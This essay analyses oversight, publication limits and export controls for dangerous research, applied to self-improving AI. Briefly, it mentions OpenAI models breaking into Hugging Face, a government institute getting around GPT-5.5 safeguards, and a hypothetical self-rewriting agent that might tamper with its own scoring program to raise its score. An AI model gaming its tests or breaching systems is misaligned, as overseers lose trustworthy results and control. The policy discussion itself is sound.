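American reviewers of dangerous biology research consider what other people might do with the results, which human-subjects boards may not consider. Since 2012, federal policy has required extra review for certain experiments with listed pathogens and toxins, such as those that make them easier to spread or harder to treat.

This extra review has not always been demanding. Reason magazine (2025) reports that one federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the *United States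 Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Agencies can still fund work that might produce such a result, but only after review. The scientist states in writing whether the project qualifies. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a safety plan. A single independent body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if possible.

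Scientists must also keep checking whether their work has crossed into the forbidden category. If it may have, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report this can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work does not qualify.

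Both rules would be useful for AI. A duty to stop midway suits research whose results nobody can predict, and audits would let a board rely less on applicants' honesty. It's too early to know how well the rules work in biology. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of funding for the riskier projects continues until the guidance is issued and the new review is running.

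The government has not extended this system to AI research. The policy covers proposals to make dangerous organisms designed by a computer, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even on software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials from several agencies will instead monitor how AI and biology are coming together. The policy does not address research on self-improving AI.

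### The research exemption in EU law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore study self-improving agents in its laboratory without meeting any of the Act's requirements.

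The exemption for work before release also covers companies, although a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the Act's compute threshold. The exemption for scientific research may be more awkward because, read literally, it might cover an AI system whose only job is to do AI research. The models that companies now use for AI research probably don't qualify, because the companies also sell them.

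Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, screens grant applications for ethical problems, including problems with AI. As at Stanford, the reviewers' power comes from the grant.

### A student project before the boards

Suppose a doctoral student wants to build an agent that rewrites its own training code. The agent is a freely available language model with 8 billion weights. In each round, it edits the code, and eight chips train a new copy for two hours. If the copy does better on a set of programming problems, it becomes the agent for the next round. The student plans 30 rounds, or 480 chip-hours.

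A human-subjects board would send the application back, because the project has no human subjects. The biosafety committee would have nothing to review either.

Yampolskiy and Fox's board would have to decide whether the work might lead to AGI. An experiment this small almost certainly won't, but a strict board would still restrict it, because it involves recursive self-improvement and the student can't prove that the agent will remain safe through 30 rewrites.

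Under Jordan's design, the project would probably count as group 2 if the agent ran on an isolated machine, and the local committee could approve it. If the student put the agent on an open network, the committee would have to seek federal advice, because the agent can correct itself. The student agrees to keep it offline.

The committee could then add its own conditions. The agent must not be able to change the test problems or the scoring program, since that may be the easiest way to raise its score. The student must read every edit before the next round. As in the biology policy, the student must stop and report within 24 hours if the agent tries to reach another machine, or if its score jumps by more than an agreed amount.

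A panel like Stanford's would address a different problem, because it instructs applicants to consider what happens if a company copies their work. Most of the danger comes from such copying. An 8-billion-weight model on an isolated machine poses no threat, but a company could use the same method on a frontier model with thousands of times as many chips. The student could describe the precautions in the published paper, as the stress-detection team agreed to do, but couldn't make the company take them.

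The review would improve this project. The protected scoring program makes the experiment safer and its results more trustworthy, and the rule for stopping adds almost no burden. A refusal would achieve much less, because the student could pay for the experiment without a grant. If chips rent for $2 an hour, it costs $960.

### Research in companies

University research influences frontier models. In 2022, for example, a team mainly from Stanford published FlashAttention, a way to train transformers faster by moving less data inside a chip, and AI companies widely adopted it. A review board could in principle have stopped it, but would have seen only a harmless gain in efficiency.

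Companies do most of the frontier work. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry. The acceleration that METR measured took place inside Anthropic, and the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. These companies pay for their own research, so a board whose power comes from grants has nothing to withhold from them. American oversight of biology has the same gap, because institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the new policy.

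A company can set up its own board, as Microsoft's research division did in 2013 with a programme that considers effects on society as well as on research subjects. But the company chooses the members and can overrule or abolish the board, which is one reason some people want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. A company could run the doctoral student's loop on a frontier model without asking anyone, even though the student would need a committee's permission to run 30 rounds of it on eight chips.

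## Limits on what researchers publish

A researcher whose result could be dangerous if others used it, such as the doctoral student with the self-rewriting agent, has several ways to limit what others learn from it.

One option is to delay publication. People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker first and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it, and the student could give safety researchers a similar head start. Another option is to publish the result without the method, reporting how far the agent's score rose but not which edits raised it. Skilled readers may still work out the method, since they would know that such a result is possible. The student could also send the full version only to vetted readers, which works if someone does the vetting and the readers keep it secret.

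AI researchers can publish a paper but withhold the model's weights. Other people can then use the model only on the owner's terms, unless they can afford to train their own. Researchers can also publish nothing, which protects the method best but prevents anyone else from checking the work.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried most of these limits when they discovered that uranium atoms could split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based largely on the physicists' own papers, describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and the idea of scientific secrecy was alien to them.

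In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause another. He asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work.

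Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, and told him to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without one, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers.

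On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr cooperated despite his doubts.

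Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They might also lose funding for their work on nuclear power if others published first, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press release had given the false impression that their main result was already public. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*.

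Columbia then gave up and let its papers appear. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, the estimate set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Restraint worked better a year later. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted their measurement kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough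 of. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, although he didn't realise it did.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route because they had missed its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. The sensitive papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, although no government had ordered this.

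By then German troops were defeating France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier accepted it. Breit also had a post at the National Research Council, whereas Szilard had relied on friends and telegrams. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor. AI has no equivalent, since researchers post papers online without waiting for a journal, and a company can build on a result without ever writing it up.

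Withholding papers can also alert rivals to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass easily from person to person. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

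Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. It then recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but withhold the details needed to repeat the work, and that those details go only to researchers who needed them. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals agreed. *Science*, however, wanted a written plan from the government for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked for them (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

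In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the board reversed its position when it met again in March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), most members now thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. They also thought the data might help health officials spot dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu.

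The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The minority thought Fouchier's data could be misused immediately. They also doubted the benefit, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. There was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board said such a system was critically needed. Its members had changed their minds about the danger, but they also had no way to carry out the compromise they preferred. Both papers came out in 2012.

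The board noted that it is better to identify dual-use problems early in a project than when a manuscript is ready. By then the authors, their colleagues and the journal's reviewers know the method.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare such cases. Publishing a result can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse. It does little for anyone who would have found the result anyway, or for anyone who lacks the skill and equipment to use it. Attackers therefore benefit most if they are able to apply a discovery but unable to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone".

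For defenders, it also matters whether an effective defence exists, how many people will look for one, and how hard it is to put in place. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss software flaws and pathogens themselves. The last column of this table extends their questions to a method that lets an AI system build more capable successors:

| | Software flaw | Altered virus | Self-improvement method |
|---|---|---|---|
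| Would dangerous users find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are common | Rarely, since it takes expert work | Leading rivals probably would |
| Could they use it once published? | Often at once | Only with a laboratory | Only with many chips, for a frontier model |
| Is there a defence? | Usually a patch within weeks | Perhaps a vaccine, perhaps nothing | No proven way to control a far more capable successor |
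| How does the defence spread? | By automatic update | By treating whole populations | Each developer has to adopt it |

Publishing a software flaw usually makes sense once the software's maker has had time to write a patch. Whether to publish the virus research is harder to decide, which is why 18 well-informed board members could split 12 to 6.

The self-improvement method looks worse than either in one respect, because a method for making AI more capable may reveal little about how to control the result. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The companies most likely to use the method are also the ones whose mistakes would matter most. Companies and governments with large data centres but weaker research teams could use it too, though they might not have discovered it themselves.

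Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse, but the main worry about self-improvement is that a well-meaning company will lose control. In an appendix they suggest treating careless users like attackers. But with careless users, the best defence may be to fix the technology itself, which researchers can attempt before they publish. The student, for example, might wait to publish until the protected scoring program had survived attempts to cheat it.

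A paper's original insight is most useful to strong research teams, its code to weaker ones, and its trained weights to people who can't afford the training. A researcher worried about leading companies should therefore withhold the insight, while one worried about criminals should withhold the weights first.

### From GPT-2 to impact statements

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called this a "staged release" in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI intended the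 delay to give it time to test for bias and to let everyone else prepare.

Before the full release, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that defenders needed access to such tools, as they do in computer security. A team at the University of Washington published code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly so that people could learn to detect it. But when the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, so a forger could use the detector too.

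OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, which might mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The two students' success shows that secrecy gave weak protection, but they had skill and computing power that many spammers lacked.

OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave people access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

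Conferences tried a milder approach. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, and a year later it moved the question into a checklist. Such a requirement may make researchers think about those harms, but it doesn't restrict what they publish, since a paper could describe a dangerous method in full and add a paragraph about the danger.

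In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and make it normal to discuss them. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider the consequences in peer review and create a separate process for judging a paper's risks. The recommendations are voluntary, and those about peer review have no effect on results that a company never submits.

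### What developers publish and withhold in 2026

Leading companies still publish test scores, long reports on the risks of new models, and some safety research, but they say much less about how they build the models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford's 2026 AI Index finds that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

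许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study of 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 per cent of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where companies now put much of their research, so it understates how much they publish. However, blog posts are not peer reviewed.

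Companies also limit access to finished models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws, only to a small group of organisations so they could prepare defences. OpenAI released to the public GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at cyberattacks. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users but allowed them from vetted users. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

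Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that in June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while the government approved customers one by one. By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' best internal models were too dangerous to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all.

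Companies often have both safety and competitive reasons to keep research secret. A company that hides a training method keeps it from both careless developers and rivals, and the two groups may overlap. The motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, which suggests a real concern about safety, although the restriction also made it harder for rivals to train on the model's answers.

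AI companies' limits on publication seem to protect commercial interests as well as prevent misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Preventing misuse alone would require the companies to remove dangerous instructions, but not commercial information.

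Business reasons are enough to explain most of AI companies' secrecy about training. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies gain little by disclosing their advances. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher said that nobody paid Google for it.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back or see what people do with it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If later testing reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a warning or a better version, but the old copies stay in use.

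Open weights are also very useful to researchers. The doctoral student's experiment depends on them, as does much academic work on what happens inside models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that open weights let people adapt models to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks closed systems that control what people read are more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open ones.

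LeCun's comparison is about misuse and control of information. Self-improvement adds another consideration, because a model that can do AI research can help develop other models. Publishing its weights would let every developer with enough chips use it for that research, even developers that never learned how to train such a model. This is a reason for secrecy only when a model can do AI research.

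### Bostrom on openness

In 2017, when most leading developers published freely, Bostrom considered the long-run effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness would probably speed up progress somewhat, but worried more that it would make the race between developers closer, because if everyone had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in their chips and data.

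Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test, and the work can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A company with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead must skip it or fall behind. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI, and developers who expect to share the gains have less reason to rush. Outsiders may also improve safety more than they improve capability, because a company can more easily fool itself about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. The company gets much more objective feedback about capability.

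He therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques, goals and plans for governing a project is generally good. Sharing code and scientific methods could be harmful near the end of a race. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may spur rivals on. He also noted that early openness does little harm, since the information would spread anyway before the dangerous stage. But if a company plans to close later, its openness now isn't a believable promise to keep sharing.

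By these standards, developers in 2026 are right to withhold methods for self-improvement and wrong to restrict evaluators who want to report on risks. Methods and evidence of risk are hard to separate completely, because evidence that AI is speeding up research may also reveal how. This was Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's study. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. Such a board could also decide which of a company's redactions are necessary.

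His argument for secrecy depends on how the leading company uses its lead. A company that hides its methods and keeps training at full speed gains a commercial advantage but does not improve safety. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许 that both open and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious harm.

### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a result is pointless if other researchers will soon find it themselves. In 1939, the French and Columbia teams discovered within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons. But German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be used for slowing them in a reactor, and the American measurements that could have corrected this mistake had been withheld.

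A simple model shows how much depends on other developers. Suppose each would take 12 months on average to discover a method independently, with the same chance of success every month. A rival gets the method when it makes the discovery itself or when someone else publishes it. The average wait is then 12 months divided by one more than the number of other developers who would publish:

| Other developers who would publish | Average wait for the rival |
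|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 months |
| 5 | 2 months |

In the model, one developer who publishes halves the delay. Joliot's team shortened a delay more drastically by publishing in 1939. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that they may as well publish because someone else soon will. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five developers in the model each publish because they think their own silence is useless, the wait falls from 12 months to two.

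Secrecy probably delays rivals by less than a year. DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, which roughly fits the independent measurements. Chinese developers have stayed that close even though the leading American companies publish little about training. They can make discoveries themselves, hire people who know the methods, and train on the outputs of released models. If a rival needs six months to rediscover a method but would need two months to apply a published version, secrecy delays it by four months.

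Four months could be enough to test a safeguard or warn a government, if the company that has the method uses the time to do so.

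## Export controls and secrecy laws applied to knowledge

The physicists of 1940 chose to keep their results secret, as most AI companies do now, but governments can also compel secrecy. American law can make it a crime to send technical knowledge abroad, to explain it to a foreign colleague or, in a few fields, to publish it at all. Officials applied these powers to nuclear physics and cryptography long before they tried them on AI.

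### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of items that have both civilian and military uses. Entry 3A090, for example, covers the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations, which depend on the reasons for controlling it. To apply, the exporter tells the bureau who the buyer is and what the item is for, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

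The rules still apply to an item after its first sale, so a foreign company that resells an American chip may need a licence too. A person who deliberately exports without one can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay a fine of $1 million for each offence.

Other letters in the codes stand for software (D) and technology (E). Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A drawing sent by email or an explanation given over the telephone can therefore be an export.

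### Deemed exports and the exclusion for research

Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in Boston who shows controlled technology to an Iranian colleague has exported it to Iran. The destination depends on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Green-card holders and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose.

If this rule applied to all of science, American universities could hardly admit foreign students to their laboratories. President Reagan addressed this in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The Soviet bloc was then collecting American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the losses. The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum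 extent possible". To control federally funded work at universities and laboratories for national security, the government must classify it, and must decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

Scientists had fought for this policy, and a 1985 editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them, and export controls are based on statutes.

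The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes research results from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly for a patent. But if the researchers let a sponsor veto publication, they lose the exclusion until the veto ends. They also lose it if they accept limits on the nationality of the team, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*. The exclusion covers only results, so the equipment and software used to produce them may still need a licence, as Brookhaven National Laboratory points out.

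The doctoral student with the self-rewriting agent could therefore explain the method to a foreign labmate and post it online without asking anyone. If the student decided that the method was too dangerous to publish, it would come under the export rules. Those rules would probably restrict sharing it only with embargoed countries and for certain buyers and uses, since no entry on the list covers such a method. But this incentive is backwards, because a researcher who may need a licence to tell one foreigner about a method can avoid the requirement by publishing it to everyone.

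### The cryptographers and the NSA

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Until then, governments had done nearly all the serious work on codes. Now the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had academic competition. Export rules at the time classed encryption devices and technical data about them as munitions.

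In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its conferences and journals might be breaking those rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman read the papers himself while the students stood beside him. The government did not prosecute anyone.

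The next year it imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and one from inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. It lifted both after protests.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated and others ignored the scheme, which also depended on nobody leaking a paper. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of the two students at Cornell. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

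By then the dispute was moving from papers to programs. In 1994 officials decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained pages of source code, could be exported without a licence, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed one.

### Bernstein v. United States

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which convert a message into a short string that can't feasibly be converted back. He wrote a small program, Snuffle, that turned any good hash function into a cipher. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed a munitions licence.

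Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held the following year that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. She later held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. When the government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, she ruled against the new rules too. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one.

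The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could hear the case, but they never did. In January 2000 the government freed most published source code and mass-market encryption products, and the judge dismissed the case in 2003. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. The government's rule change gave the cryptographers nearly everything they wanted, much more than they won in court.

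Some of the old export controls remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* still list encryption code as the exception to the rule that published information needs no licence.

### What defeated the encryption controls

American export controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreign buyers, mainly because foreigners could write it themselves. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An American company that obeyed the controls lost the sale, and the buyer got strong encryption from a foreign supplier.

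The encryption that companies could easily export was also too weak to sell for long. For much of the 1990s, the limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Online shopping needed stronger encryption, so software companies and their customers lobbied against the controls. Bernstein's court victories added pressure, but the government could have kept appealing if it had thought the policy was still worth defending.

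The controls had an effect while they lasted. The NSA could not stop academic papers on cryptography, which had spread by the early 1980s, but companies obeyed the rules for almost two decades longer, so browsers sold abroad used weaker encryption than American ones. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s.

Foreign competition is also a problem for AI controls, because Chinese models are only months behind. But commercial pressure might favor secrecy this time, since AI companies want to hide how they train their models, whereas software companies wanted to sell strong encryption. A law requiring AI companies to keep training methods secret would mostly require what they already do. They would resist a limit on whom they could hire, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

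### Information that is secret from birth

For nuclear weapons, American law goes much further than export control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. The law makes no exception for a private citizen who works something out alone from library books. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

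The government tested this idea in court once. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When the magazine sent material to the Department of Energy to check, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication.

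Judge Robert Warren granted the order. He accepted that the article wouldn't let a reader build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would limit its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People who want to restrict self-improving AI also weigh a recoverable loss against an irreversible one.

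The order held for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. The notes to *Restricted Research*, a draft article for an AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, point out that the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the right to free speech.

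The leak did little visible harm. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and anyone else would first have needed an atomic bomb to set one off. Making an atomic bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and controls on those materials still worked after the leak.

An AI version of born-secret law would have no physical material like plutonium on which to base its definition of restricted data. It might define the term as any method that makes frontier models cheaper to train or more capable. That definition would have covered even an efficiency gain like FlashAttention, and its inventors would have committed a crime by telling a colleague about it.

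### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower and applies to patent applications. Patent officials show applications with possible military importance to defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may claim compensation, but faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. More than 5,000 orders are in force. According to If Anyone Builds It, the government has imposed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

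Patent secrecy orders work only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office never sees a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret, or one that a researcher publishes without filing an application. For AI, the orders would mainly affect small inventors who need patents to raise money.

### The question the courts left open

No American court has made a final ruling on whether the government may stop people from publishing dangerous technical information that they worked out without access to secrets. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation before a court could block it. Judge Warren thought the design of a weapon was different from a history.

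A method for self-improving AI might do irreparable damage, but the government would struggle to show that it was direct and immediate, because someone with a large data centre would first have to use the method, succeed and lose control of the result. The constitution gives its strongest protection to a paper about the method.

A control on model weights would probably stand a better chance in court than a ban on papers. The panel in Bernstein's case limited its reasoning to source code, which people read, and did not address compiled programs. Weights are more like compiled programs, since people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks. A developer could still argue that publishing weights is how researchers share their work.

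### From machine learning in general to model weights

In 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging" technologies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then asked for public comments in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The AI section of its list included neural networks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary computation, speech recognition and planning. The list gave game playing as an example of planning, which made it broad enough to cover Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

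Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing each technology, whether controls would hold back American development, and whether the controls would work. A licence requirement for neural networks in general would have failed all three tests. The notice also excluded fundamental research from any controls. In January 2020 the bureau placed export controls on one narrow AI product, software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images.

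In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security would generally have approved exports to close allies and refused those to most other destinations. The bureau believed that no existing model had reached the threshold.

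The rule exempted published weights and closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open one. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt, wherever the open model came from. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that these exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. This is fair for open models, but the weights that matter most for self-improvement are the unpublished ones that companies use internally, and the rule covered those above the threshold.

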